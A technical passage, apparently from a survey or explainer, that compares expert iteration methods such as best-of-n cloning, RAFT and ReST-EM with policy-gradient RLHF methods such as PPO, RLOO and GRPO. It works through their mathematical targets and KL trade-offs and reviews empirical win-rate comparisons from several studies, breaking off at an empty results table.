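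They tested ReST-EM on Google's PaLM 2 models with 7,500 competition math problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. On MATH, test accuracy rose by 5.9 percentage points for PaLM 2-S and by 6.3 for the larger PaLM 2-L. Training on the models' own solutions also worked better than training on human-written ones, even with the same 5,000 or so questions and one solution to each.

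Repeating the loop helped on MATH, where PaLM 2-L reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many solutions per problem. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and test accuracy fell in the second although training accuracy kept rising. The researchers attributed this to overfitting on a small set of problems. Their main baseline was fine-tuning on human solutions, so the experiment supports expert iteration as a training method but doesn't show how it compares with a policy gradient.

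### Where the identity breaks

After the first step, the accepted answers come from an older version of the policy. Multiplying an old sample's gradient by the ratio u = π_new(y | x)/π_old(y | x) corrects the estimate of ∇p, but ordinary fine-tuning leaves this ratio out. If training has raised a correct answer's probability from 2% to 10%, the policy gradient gives that sample a weight of 5, while fine-tuning still gives it a weight of 1. Fine-tuning therefore gives relatively more weight to correct answers whose probability has grown less, which pushes the proportions among correct answers back toward those of the old policy. The policy gradient has no such target, because p depends only on the total probability of correct answers.

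*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), following work by Qin and Springenberg, proves that fine-tuning on filtered answers still maximises a lower bound on the RL objective. The proof replaces the ratio u with 1 + log u, which is never larger. The two are equal at u = 1, but at u = 5 the replacement is only about 2.6. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a remedy that restores the ratio and clips it between 0.2 and 1.8. Xiong and colleagues improved RAFT's accuracy with a similar correction that included PPO-style clipping.

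Imitating old samples also limits how much the policy can improve in one round. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that an objective without negative examples keeps the policy closer to the one that generated the answers, so further progress eventually requires new samples.

With a finite number of draws, the estimate of ∇p is correct on average, but the estimate of ∇log p isn't, because a prompt with no accepted answer contributes nothing. Tajwar and colleagues show that with N draws the weight on a prompt is (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)/p instead of 1/p. With eight draws and p = 0.1, all eight answers are wrong 43% of the time, and the weight is 5.7 instead of 10. With p = 0.01, it is 7.7 instead of 100. The weight cannot exceed N, so the logarithm strongly emphasizes hard prompts only when developers draw many answers.

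This limit is serious in practice. ReST-EM found at least one correct solution for only about 5,000 of its 7,500 MATH problems, so the model learned nothing directly from roughly a third of the problems. Davis and Recht point out that a program could keep sampling until it has a fixed number of correct answers, which gives an exact estimate of ∇log p. But at p = 0.01, each correct answer takes 100 draws on average. In *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) instead fix the total number of draws and divide them unequally among prompts, based on the prompts' acceptance rates and gradient sizes. They report that this version of RAFT learns two to four times as fast as the usual one. RL has the same problem, since RLOO and GRPO also give every answer a weight of zero when all the answers to a prompt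 are wrong.

RLHF normally uses graded rewards, which change the objective. If expert iteration keeps every answer that scores above a threshold, the identity still holds, but p becomes the probability of passing the threshold. The first step therefore treats a barely passing answer the same as an excellent one, whereas RLHF maximises the average score.

If expert iteration keeps the best of n answers, the selection depends only on how the answers rank, not on the size of their scores. Ignoring ties, an answer that beats a share s of the model's answers is n × sⁿ⁻¹ times as common in the selected data as in the original draws. The first step of fine-tuning on best-of-16 selections is therefore a policy gradient step with 16 × s¹⁵ as the reward. This reward is 13.8 for an answer better than 99% of the others, 3.3 for one better than 90%, and about 0.0005 for a median answer.

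EM can also handle graded rewards directly. An older method called reward-weighted regression keeps all the answers and weights each by the exponential of its reward. However, it maximises the logarithm of the average exponential reward, which favours a few very high scores more than the plain average does.

### Is GRPO only filtered fine-tuning?

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that GRPO reduces to a form of supervised learning. In many RL problems, an action changes the environment in uncertain ways, and the algorithm has to work out which of many actions deserves credit for a later reward. In text generation, each action only adds a token, and GRPO spreads the final reward evenly over the tokens. Samineni and colleagues conclude that the problem is a contextual bandit, in which an agent sees a situation, makes one choice and gets a reward immediately.

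They then drop the KL penalty, assume that all probability ratios stay within the clipping range, and use a right-or-wrong reward. This reduces GRPO to a weighted sum that raises the log-probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones, which they call filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning.

Their experiments used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each method drew five answers per question from the current policy. The accuracies for two sizes of Qwen2.5 model, in per cent, were:

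| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 55.2 | 42.4 | 76.9 | 70.8 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers only | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| Lowering wrong answers only | 55.3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |
| Both | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |

The version that uses both correct and wrong answers came close to GRPO in most of these tests. On GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, it scored 91.5% to GRPO's 92.1%. But it is hardly supervised fine-tuning in the usual sense. It gives correct answers a constant weight of 0.5 and wrong answers −0.5, which is a policy gradient with a fixed baseline of 0.5. It also keeps GRPO's clipping and probability ratios and skips prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong. The experiment is good evidence that GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds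 little, but it doesn't show that GRPO is equivalent to expert iteration, which never lowers an answer's probability directly.

Training only on correct answers is much closer to expert iteration, and its results are mixed. It beat GRPO by 6 points on Countdown with the smaller model but lost by 18 points with the larger one. Samineni and colleagues give no margins of error, so it's hard to tell how much of this is chance.

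Training on wrong answers alone scored zero on Countdown at both sizes, even though its first step would match that of imitation on average without the skipping rule. This is a reason for caution when comparing methods by their expected gradients. The skipping rule probably contributed to the failure. At p = 0.01, only 4% of wrong answers have a correct one among the other four, so the rule removes about 96% of the average update from wrong answers and almost none of the update from correct ones.

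A contextual bandit is itself a simple kind of RL problem, so the argument shows that GRPO solves an easy version of RL, not that it does something other than RL. The assumption that credit is spread evenly fits GRPO and RLOO but not PPO, which uses a value network. GRPO's original formula also divides each answer's update by the answer's length, which weakens the penalty per token on long wrong answers. In the Countdown runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, wrong answers grew much longer under GRPO and under the version that used both correct and wrong answers, but not under training on correct answers only.

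The other assumptions suit verifiers better than human preferences. Removing the KL penalty made only a modest difference in these tests, where the reward came from checking the final answer. The penalty matters more with a learned reward model, whose scores also don't divide answers into correct and wrong.

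## Do both methods aim at the same final model?

If training worked perfectly, with unlimited samples and a model that could represent any distribution over answers, RLHF and expert iteration would each lead to a distribution with a known formula. For a right-or-wrong reward, the two formulas agree when the KL penalty becomes very weak. For graded rewards they usually differ, although expert iteration that copies best-of-n sampling comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model.

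### The target of RLHF

For each prompt, the policy with the highest value of the RLHF objective J is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this formula for r and substituting the result into J gives

J = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising J means reducing the divergence from π* to zero, which only π* does. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents that take a sequence of actions. If one answer scores β higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e (about 2.72) times as large under π* as under the reference model. An answer that the reference model never gives still has zero probability under π*.

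Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update of beliefs in which the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. They point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, even if the reward perfectly measures human preferences. They conclude that RL is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, because it ruins the model if the divergence is left out, and minimising a divergence works without RL. Their distinction between choosing a target distribution and choosing a procedure to approach it is useful even if one doubts that conclusion. RLHF and expert iteration can differ in their target or their procedure.

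### The target of best-of-n cloning

A model that perfectly imitates best-of-n selections gives each answer with the same probability as best-of-n sampling. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive this probability in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. For an answer y, let F be the share of the reference model's draws that score no higher than y, and F₋ the share that score strictly lower. If no two answers have the same score, best-of-n returns y with probability Fⁿ − F₋ⁿ.

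The four answers in the earlier example each have a probability of 25% under the reference model. For these answers, the table compares best-of-4 with the RLHF target at β = 0.89, where both are 0.59 nats from the reference model.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Best-of-4 | 68.4% | 25.4% | 5.9% | 0.4% |
| RLHF target, β = 0.89 | 69.7% | 22.7% | 7.4% | 0.3% |

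The average reward is 1.61 in both cases, but the resemblance depends on the scores. If A scored 20 instead of 2, the best-of-4 row would stay the same, while RLHF with the same β would give A almost all the probability.

When repeated answers are negligible, the factor from the previous section applies, n × sⁿ⁻¹ for an answer that beats a share s of the others. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers. The average of log s is −1/n, so the divergence comes to

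log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4, the formula gives 0.64 nats. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound, though many papers treated it as exact. It assumes that all n draws are different, but a repeated answer adds no new option to choose from. In the four-answer example, the true divergence is 0.59 nats. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

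The bound is tight when every answer is so improbable that n draws almost never repeat one, but loose for prompts with a short, predictable reply. Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" and found a clear gap between the bound and the actual distance at n of about 20. Published comparisons that use the formula therefore tend to overstate how far best-of-n moves from the reference model, which makes best-of-n look slightly worse than it is.

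### The number of rounds plays the part of β

Selection compounds over rounds, as noted earlier, so M ideal rounds of best-of-n equal a single round of best-of-nᴹ. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, use this rule and also show that best-of-n is exactly the RLHF target for a different reward. If the reward is log s, the logarithm of the share of reference answers that y beats, and β is 1/(n − 1), then exp(r/β) equals sⁿ⁻¹, which is the best-of-n factor up to a constant. (With repeated answers, the reward needs a small correction.) For rounds of best-of-4, this gives:

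| Rounds | Equivalent to | KL divergence, at most | β for the reward log s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best-of-4 | 0.64 nats | 1/3 |
| 2 | Best-of-16 | 1.84 nats | 1/15 |
| 3 | Best-of-64 | 3.17 nats | 1/63 |

Each round moves the model at most 0.64 nats from the previous version, but these distances don't add up to the total. The third round adds 1.34 nats to the bound on the distance from the original model, about twice as much as the first. Running a few more rounds therefore weakens the implicit KL penalty quickly. With unlimited rounds, all the probability goes to the top-scoring answer, as it does in RLHF when β goes to zero.

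The reward log s penalises bad answers more than it rewards excellent ones. An answer's reward rises by 2.3 if it moves from the 1st percentile to the 10th, but by only about 0.1 if it moves from the 90th to the 99th. RLHF with the raw score doesn't have this asymmetry built in.

Expert iteration can also aim at RLHF's target if it selects answers differently. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a rule that picks one of the n answers at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β), instead of always taking the best. As n grows, the rule's output approaches π*, and the paper gives tight bounds on the remaining difference. Imitating these selections would lead to the same model as RLHF, so the difference between the targets comes from the selection rule, not from imitation. A second ideal round would multiply the answers' relative probabilities by exp(r/β) again,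 which is the same as halving β.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

Suppose a verifier accepts 25% of the reference model's answers to a prompt. A model that learns to imitate the correct answers perfectly will match the distribution from the E-step, which is the reference model conditioned on success. Each correct answer is then four times as likely as before. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL divergence from the reference model is the logarithm of one over the success probability, which here is log 4, or 1.39 nats. A second round changes nothing, because every answer is now correct and the filter keeps them all.

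RLHF's formula multiplies the probability of each correct answer by exp(1/β), leaves the probabilities of wrong answers unchanged, and then divides them all by Z. The success rate rises from 25% to 48% at β = 1, 71% at β = 0.5, 98% at β = 0.2 and 99.99% at β = 0.1. The relative probabilities of the correct answers stay the same, so as β goes to zero the policy approaches the same conditioned model that expert iteration reaches in one round.

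Best-of-4 takes longer to get there because it must return an answer even when all four draws are wrong. One ideal round gives a success rate of 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, and two rounds give 99%. To produce the conditioned model, a procedure must discard failures and, for a single prompt, keep sampling until it finds a success.

RL with no penalty can end at a different model from RLHF with a very small penalty. Suppose the 25% consists of two correct answers with probabilities of 15% and 10%. The conditioned model gives them 60% and 40%. But a policy that always gives the first answer, or splits its probability evenly between the two, also earns the maximum reward, and RL without a penalty may end at any such mixture. The conditioned model is the closest of these to the reference model, at 1.39 nats, while a policy that always gives the first answer is 1.90 nats away. In the small model that stores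 one number per answer, the policy gradient raises the probability of the likelier correct answer faster, so the split would end up more lopsided than 60 to 40.

Removing duplicates, as Havrilla and colleagues did, also changes expert iteration's target. In this example, 96 draws, the number they used, would almost certainly include both correct answers. The filter would keep one copy of each, so the model would learn to give them equally often.

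### How close does best-of-n come to the best trade-off?

With graded rewards, the answer depends on what one wants to maximise. RLHF's target, π*, has the highest average reward possible at its KL divergence, because any distribution with a higher average reward at the same divergence would have a higher J, and π* maximises J. Best-of-n can therefore match π*'s average reward at that divergence but not exceed it.

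If the reference model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, RLHF's target shifts the whole curve up by 1/β without changing its width, and the KL divergence is 1/(2β²). Best-of-n raises the average score less at the same divergence. At 0.64 nats, the increase is 1.13 for RLHF's target and 1.03 for best-of-4. At 3.17 nats, it is 2.52 for RLHF's target and 2.34 for best-of-64. Best-of-n also produces a narrower range of scores.

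In this case, RLHF's average reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* notes that this pattern appeared in experiments with both RL and best-of-n, and was later shown theoretically to be an upper limit.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves exactly when the two targets coincide, assuming that no two draws have the same score. The scores must have an upper limit, and the amounts by which answers fall short of it must follow an exponential distribution (many small shortfalls and few large ones) with mean β(n − 1). For example, if the mean shortfall is 1.5, best-of-4 equals the RLHF target at β = 0.5. There is no particular reason to expect a reward model's scores to be distributed this way.

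*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves a more general result for long answers. If an answer consists of m independent tokens, its reward is the sum of the tokens' rewards, and n grows exponentially with m, then the KL divergence between best-of-n and the RLHF target, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows. Real tokens depend on earlier ones, so Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the proof to sequences in which each token depends on a limited stretch of preceding text. Their proof still requires the reward to be a sum of scores for local pieces of text, whereas a reward model scores the answer as a whole.

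This result also has limited practical value because n grows exponentially. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer requires n = exp(10), or about 22,000 draws. The theorem also concerns the divergence per token, so the total difference between the two distributions need not vanish.

The case for best-of-n is stronger if the goal is to maximise the win rate against the reference model. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, argue that this is the natural goal when rewards come only from comparisons, because comparisons determine the order of answers but not the scale of their scores. The Bradley-Terry formula gives score differences a meaning, so this argument is strongest for readers who doubt the formula. They prove that the best policy at a given distance from the reference model multiplies each answer's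 probability by exp(c × s), where s is the share of the reference model's answers that it beats and the constant c sets the distance. Best-of-n wins n/(n + 1) of the time. Its largest gap to the optimum is at n = 2, where it wins 66.7% of the time and the best policy at the same distance wins 67.6%.

These figures assume that each answer has a negligible probability. Beirami and colleagues also worked through a model with only three possible answers. The trade-off curves were again almost the same, but the distributions over answers could be very different. So two methods can do equally well on this trade-off and still produce different models.

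*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for procedures that can only draw answers from the reference model and evaluate them. Among these, best-of-n is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor, while more sophisticated procedures achieve higher average reward. With a right-or-wrong reward, average reward is a special case of win rate, so the two measures no longer conflict.

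### When the loop generates its own comparisons

RLHF's target doesn't change during training because the reward function and the reference model are fixed. If the developer replaces the reference model with the trained one and starts again, the next target is π_ref × exp(2r/β), so the effective penalty halves. Repeating this enough times leads to the same extreme as endless rounds of best-of-n.

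In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study such loops for identity preference optimisation (IPO), which trains directly on pairwise comparisons without a reward model. In IPO, an answer's reward is effectively its chance of beating an answer drawn from the sampling distribution. If that second answer comes from the reference model and the better answer always wins, this reward is s, and IPO's target is the win-rate optimum that Gui and colleagues derived.

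In the iterated version, each trained policy influences both the answers and the reference model used in the next round. Chen and colleagues prove that aggressive updates on mostly self-generated answers can fail in two ways. If preferences rank the answers consistently and are stronger between answers further apart in the ranking, the policy can collapse onto a few answers. If preferences are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the policy can oscillate forever. Other settings of the update strength, the share of outside answers and the speed of reference updates guarantee convergence. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a related method that trains on pairs of answers, behaves similarly.

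Only the first failure also occurs in expert iteration with a fixed reward model. Repeated best-of-n concentrates on the top answer unless the developer stops it, but nothing makes it oscillate, because the reward model gives every answer a single number and the resulting preferences can't be circular. Oscillation becomes possible if people or a judge model supply new pairwise comparisons in every round.

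### Training towards the best-of-n distribution

In practice, fine-tuning on best-of-n selections often falls well short of matching the best-of-n distribution. Gui and colleagues tried it with n = 8 and found only a marginal improvement over the reference model. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, also couldn't get a good trade-off between reward and KL divergence with it. Several groups have therefore looked for better ways to reach that distribution.

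One option is to reverse the order of the two models in the KL divergence. Imitation minimises KL(π_BoN ‖ π), which mainly penalises the policy for missing answers that best-of-n would give. RL minimises a divergence with the policy first, which mainly penalises the policy for giving answers that the target would rarely give. Both divergences are zero only when the policy matches the target, so perfect training would give the same result with either order. When training is imperfect, imitation tends to leave the policy too spread out, and the reverse order tends to concentrate it too much.

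Variational best-of-n uses the reverse order. Amini and colleagues estimate s for each answer from a few hundred reference samples, computed in advance, and then run PPO with a reward based on s. The number n becomes a setting in the formula, so a larger n requires no extra samples. They trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, with several strengths of regularisation for each method, and counted which models were on the frontier, meaning that no other trained model had both a better result and a lower KL divergence. The shares of the frontier were:

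| Method | Frontier for win rate | Frontier for average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO with the usual RLHF objective | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

PPO does much better on average reward than on win rate, as expected, because its objective maximises average reward. Actual best-of-n sampling still outperformed all four, though it uses n times as much compute per answer.

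When a 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained to summarize Reddit posts, variational best-of-n clearly beat PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 and performed about the same at higher ones. The comparison used n = 100 for variational best-of-n and β = 0.05 for PPO. There is no general rule for converting n into β for raw scores, so PPO might have done better with another β.

BOND, from Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, combines the two orders of the divergence, so its update is part imitation and part policy gradient. In a summarisation test with n = 8, an equal mixture reduced both divergences, while pure imitation lagged behind on reward. The practical version, J-BOND, draws two answers from a slowly updated copy of the policy and one from the policy itself. It imitates the better of the copy's two answers and penalises the policy's own answer if it scores below both.

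The researchers compared J-BOND on Gemma 7B with REINFORCE, which used two answers per prompt, a leave-one-out baseline and four values of β from 0.001 to 1. J-BOND achieved more reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE did at any of the four values, and Google used it for some released Gemma models. But part of the improvement came from J-BOND's slowly updated copy of the model. When the researchers replaced it with a copy refreshed every 50 steps, the reward rose just as fast but the KL divergence grew considerably more. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of aiming at best-of-n.

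BoNBoN, from Gui and colleagues, trains a model on the best and worst of n answers without using a policy gradient. Under the ideal best-of-n distribution, the log-probability gap between these two answers exceeds the reference model's gap by an average of (n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), or about 18 nats for n = 8. BoNBoN trains the model towards that value and also trains it to imitate the best answer. Without the imitation term, the model can widen the gap while making both answers less likely, and in practice it tended to write very long responses.

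In dialogue tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, BoNBoN won about 85% of comparisons with little change in response length, while DPO and IPO nearly doubled the length at comparable win rates. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect these differences in length. Gui and colleagues didn't test PPO, so their experiments show an advantage over other methods that train on pairs, not over RLHF.

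## Which performs better when the reward comes from human preferences?

In direct tests with reward models trained on human preferences, simple policy-gradient methods such as RLOO have matched expert iteration or beaten it, usually by a few percentage points. PPO did much better than expert iteration in one study and much worse in others. The tests date from 2023 to 2025, and most report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to a fixed comparison answer.

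According to Dubois and colleagues, OpenAI disclosed that it had used PPO for only one model in its instruct series, text-davinci-003, although text-davinci-002 already worked very well without it. OpenAI also had a method called FeedME, which fine-tuned on model-written answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. This is expert iteration with people in place of the reward model. OpenAI's experience helped lead some researchers to doubt that RL mattered much.

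### PPO against one round of expert iteration

Dubois and colleagues ran one of the first controlled comparisons in 2023. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations, and crowdworkers then compared two of its answers to each of 10,000 other instructions. PPO and expert iteration used the same reward model, trained on these choices, and the same 20,000 further instructions. Crowdworkers judged the results on 805 test instructions, with text-davinci-003 as the comparison. The researchers also repeated the experiment with language models imitating the crowdworkers, both as labellers and as judges. The win rates, in per cent, were:

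| Method | Human feedback | Simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 55.1 | 46.8 |
| Best-of-1024, without training | 50.7 | 45.0 |
| Expert iteration, one round | 45.7 | 41.9 |
| Starting model | 44.3 | 36.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred answer of each pair | 37.9 | 36.6 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. With human feedback, PPO's 9.4-point lead over expert iteration is therefore far too large to be chance, but expert iteration's 1.4-point lead over the starting model could easily be chance. Expert iteration gained more with simulated feedback (5.2 points), but still less than PPO (10.1 points).

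PPO outperformed expert iteration with fewer samples. Expert iteration worked best with 16 answers to each of the 20,000 instructions, or 320,000 answers in all. PPO performed best after 40 to 80 steps of 512 answers each, or at most about 41,000 in all.

Selecting the best answers worked well, but training a model to imitate them worked less well. Returning the best of 16 answers from the starting model gave a human win rate of 51%, while a model fine-tuned on such answers reached only 45.7%. Gui and colleagues had a similar result with best-of-8, described above. The last row of the table shows an even weaker form of selection, in which people rather than a reward model pick the better of two answers. Training on their picks lowered the human win rate by 6.4 points.

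The comparison covers only one round of expert iteration, and more rounds might have narrowed the gap. The study's closest equivalent to repeated expert iteration is Quark, which sorts each batch of answers into groups by reward and trains on the top group, with a KL penalty. Over 390 steps of Quark training, the reward of its samples rose, but its simulated win rate was 35.6%, slightly below that of the starting model. Quark is a poor substitute for ordinary expert iteration, however, because it ranks answers to different prompts against each other, so prompts that tend to get high scores can dominate the selection.

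### When to stop, and whose preferences to use

The result also depends on when training stops. As PPO took more steps, or as best-of-n and expert iteration used a larger n, the reward model's score kept rising, but the win rate rose at first and then fell. PPO's win rate peaked within the first 80 of a possible 390 steps, and best-of-n's did not improve between n = 16 and n = 1024. A developer who trained with each method to the highest possible reward would be comparing two over-optimised models, and the winner might only be the one that had deteriorated less.

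This pattern disappeared when Dubois and colleagues replaced the crowdworkers with a single GPT-4 prompt. The win rates no longer fell, and best-of-1024 performed much better than PPO, which contradicts the results with people. This is probably because GPT-4 is too consistent. A single human judgement differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 10% for the GPT-4 prompt. A reward model can learn consistent preferences more accurately, so strong selection does less harm. When the researchers randomly flipped a quarter of the simulated labels, over-optimisation returned.

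Noise in the preference data can thus change which method looks best, which is a reason to be cautious about studies that use a language model both to supply the reward and to judge the answers.

### Expert iteration against simpler policy gradients

Ahmadian and colleagues compared several RL algorithms with RAFT in 2024. RAFT imitates the best of k answers in many small rounds instead of a single large one. They used one summarisation task and one dialogue task, and all methods except DPO trained against the same reward model within each setting. GPT-4 judged answers to 1,000 test prompts, comparing them with the reference summaries or with the answers that people had preferred in the dialogue data. The win rates, in per cent, were:

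| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, k = 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE with a running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

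RLOO beat RAFT in all six comparisons with the same number of answers per prompt (k). RLOO with two answers also beat RAFT with four in two of the three settings. But with 1,000 test prompts, a difference of less than about 4 points could be chance, and only two of the six gaps are larger than that, 4.7 points on summaries with k = 4 and 9.9 points on Pythia dialogue with k = 2. RLOO's score on Pythia dialogue fell by 3.9 points when k rose from 2 to 4, although more samples should help. This gives an idea of how much the figures vary for other reasons.

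RLOO's average lead over RAFT was 5.3 points with two answers per prompt (k = 2) and 2.4 points with four. A smaller gap is to be expected with more answers, because choosing the better of two is very weak selection. RAFT gives that answer full weight even if it is hardly better than the other, whereas a larger k makes the top answer more likely to be good. The study doesn't show whether RLOO would keep its lead at k = 16, the number that worked best for Dubois and colleagues.

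### Noisy rewards and stronger penalties

Ahmadian and colleagues ran two further tests of what happens when the ranking of answers becomes less reliable. In the first, they added random noise to every reward, with a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5. This lowered the true rewards of both RAFT and RLOO, but RAFT lost much more when the standard deviation was 3 or 5.

The update rules explain why. Suppose two answers differ by 1 in true reward, and the noise in each reward has a standard deviation of 3. The worse answer then gets the higher noisy reward about 41% of the time. RAFT imitates the worse answer in those cases, which cancels most of its updates towards the better one, so its average push towards the better answer is about 19% as large as it would be without noise. RLOO weights its updates by the difference between the noisy rewards. Because the noise averages to zero, RLOO's average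 update is the same as it would be without noise, although individual updates vary more.

This is an advantage when errors are random. Reward models also make systematic errors, such as overrating long answers, and these don't average out under either method. The test therefore provides little evidence about over-optimisation, which the researchers say they did not study.

The second test used a stronger KL penalty, with β between 0.1 and 1, for Pythia on dialogue with k = 2. At β = 0.1, both methods ended equally far from the reference model, but RLOO earned more reward. At higher values, RAFT earned less reward and also moved further from the reference model, which the penalty is supposed to prevent.

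Their version of RAFT uses the penalty only to rank answers. For example, two answers might have scores of 2.0 and 1.5, after training has raised their log-probabilities by 2 and 0.5 compared with the reference model. At β = 0.5, their rewards after the penalty are 1.0 and 1.25, so RAFT imitates the second answer and moves its probability even further from the reference model. RLOO gives the answers weights of −0.25 and +0.25, so it also lowers the probability of the first answer, which has drifted most. Because imitation can only raise the probability of answers, a penalty used only for ranking does little to limit drift. Expert iteration can limit drift in other ways, such as fewer rounds or a penalty in the fine-tuning loss, so this test shows a weakness of one version.

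### Was PPO well tuned?

RAFT with k = 4 beat PPO by 5.6 points on summaries, 12.9 on Pythia dialogue and 31.3 on Llama dialogue. This seems to contradict the earlier result for LLaMA 7B, where PPO beat expert iteration easily. But the PPO runs in the later study, especially on Llama dialogue, were probably far from the best that PPO can do.

On Llama dialogue, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, hardly more than a short sentence, while RAFT's averaged 62.4 and RLOO's 60.6. GPT-4 was choosing the more helpful response, so the short answers may have counted against PPO.

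The vanilla policy gradient, which keeps PPO's value network but sets λ = 1 and drops clipping and probability ratios, won 52.3% of comparisons on Llama dialogue, 20 points more than PPO. Clipping mattered little in these runs, as noted earlier, so most of the improvement probably came from λ, which sets how far PPO relies on the value network. Dubois and colleagues also used λ = 1, and they started the value network from the reward model, which worked much better for them than starting it from the SFT model. PPO's 32.0% therefore probably understates how well it would do with these choices.

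The search over learning rates was also coarse. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two values for PPO and three for RAFT and RLOO, and chose 1e-6, the lowest value they tried, for every method. For the Llama runs, they took the batch size and length of training from the original RAFT paper. These settings suited RAFT well enough that it nearly tied with RLOO, but they may not have suited PPO.

Still, better tuning may not put PPO ahead of RAFT. The vanilla policy gradient, which avoids the worst of these problems, trailed RAFT with k = 2 by 1.7, 1.3 and 6.1 points in the three settings. But RAFT drew two answers per prompt, and some of its lead may come from the extra samples. REINFORCE with a running-average baseline, which draws only one, matched RAFT with k = 2 on Pythia dialogue and trailed it by 1.4 points on summaries.

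Mukobi and colleagues had a similar experience with PPO when they tested SuperHF in 2023. They trained LLaMA 7B models on questions from five datasets. They used one reward model for training and another, fitted to different prompts, for testing. They started from three versions of the model: the base model, one fine-tuned on preferred answers, and one fine-tuned on about 12,000 demonstrations. PPO didn't improve the test reward when it started from the base model, but SuperHF did. Both methods improved it substantially when they started from the version trained on demonstrations, and SuperHF clearly improved it more.

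GPT-4 also compared answers from eight models, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo ratings. The SuperHF model that started from the version trained on demonstrations came first. Both PPO models and the SuperHF model that started from the base model did poorly, which suggests that they had over-optimised the reward. However, no single ranking fits all of GPT-4's choices, because it preferred the top-rated SuperHF model to Alpaca, Alpaca to the model fine-tuned on preferred answers, and that model to the top-rated SuperHF model.

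Their tuning records are probably more informative than the final scores. In sweeps totalling 100 runs, training diverged in 37% of the PPO runs and in none of the SuperHF runs. The reward rose in 85.4% of the SuperHF runs but in only 15.0% of the PPO runs. The researchers spent months and hundreds of runs on PPO, while SuperHF worked well from its first implementation. Once they found good settings, the two methods were about equally stable across 20 random seeds.

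This supports the view that filtered imitation is easier to get right, but it is weaker evidence about how good each method can become. SuperHF chose each training example from 16 answers, so the two methods didn't have the same sampling budget. SuperHF also takes only one training step before drawing new answers, which makes it more like RL than the single large round that did badly against PPO.

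### Seventeen algorithms with equal tuning budgets

The largest comparison, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), tested seventeen algorithms on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma models in more than 3,500 training runs. Every algorithm got the same tuning budget, a grid of three learning rates, three KL penalty strengths and three values of an algorithm-specific setting. The study used the same two kinds of task as the 2024 study and measured win rates against the starting model. It names best-of-n cloning as one of five consistently top-performing methods, along with IPO, DPO, REINFORCE and GRPO.

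Their win rates support this only for summaries. The table gives the results for the relevant methods, in per cent, from judges with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Summaries, 2B judge | Summaries, 7B judge | Dialogue, 2B judge | Dialogue, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
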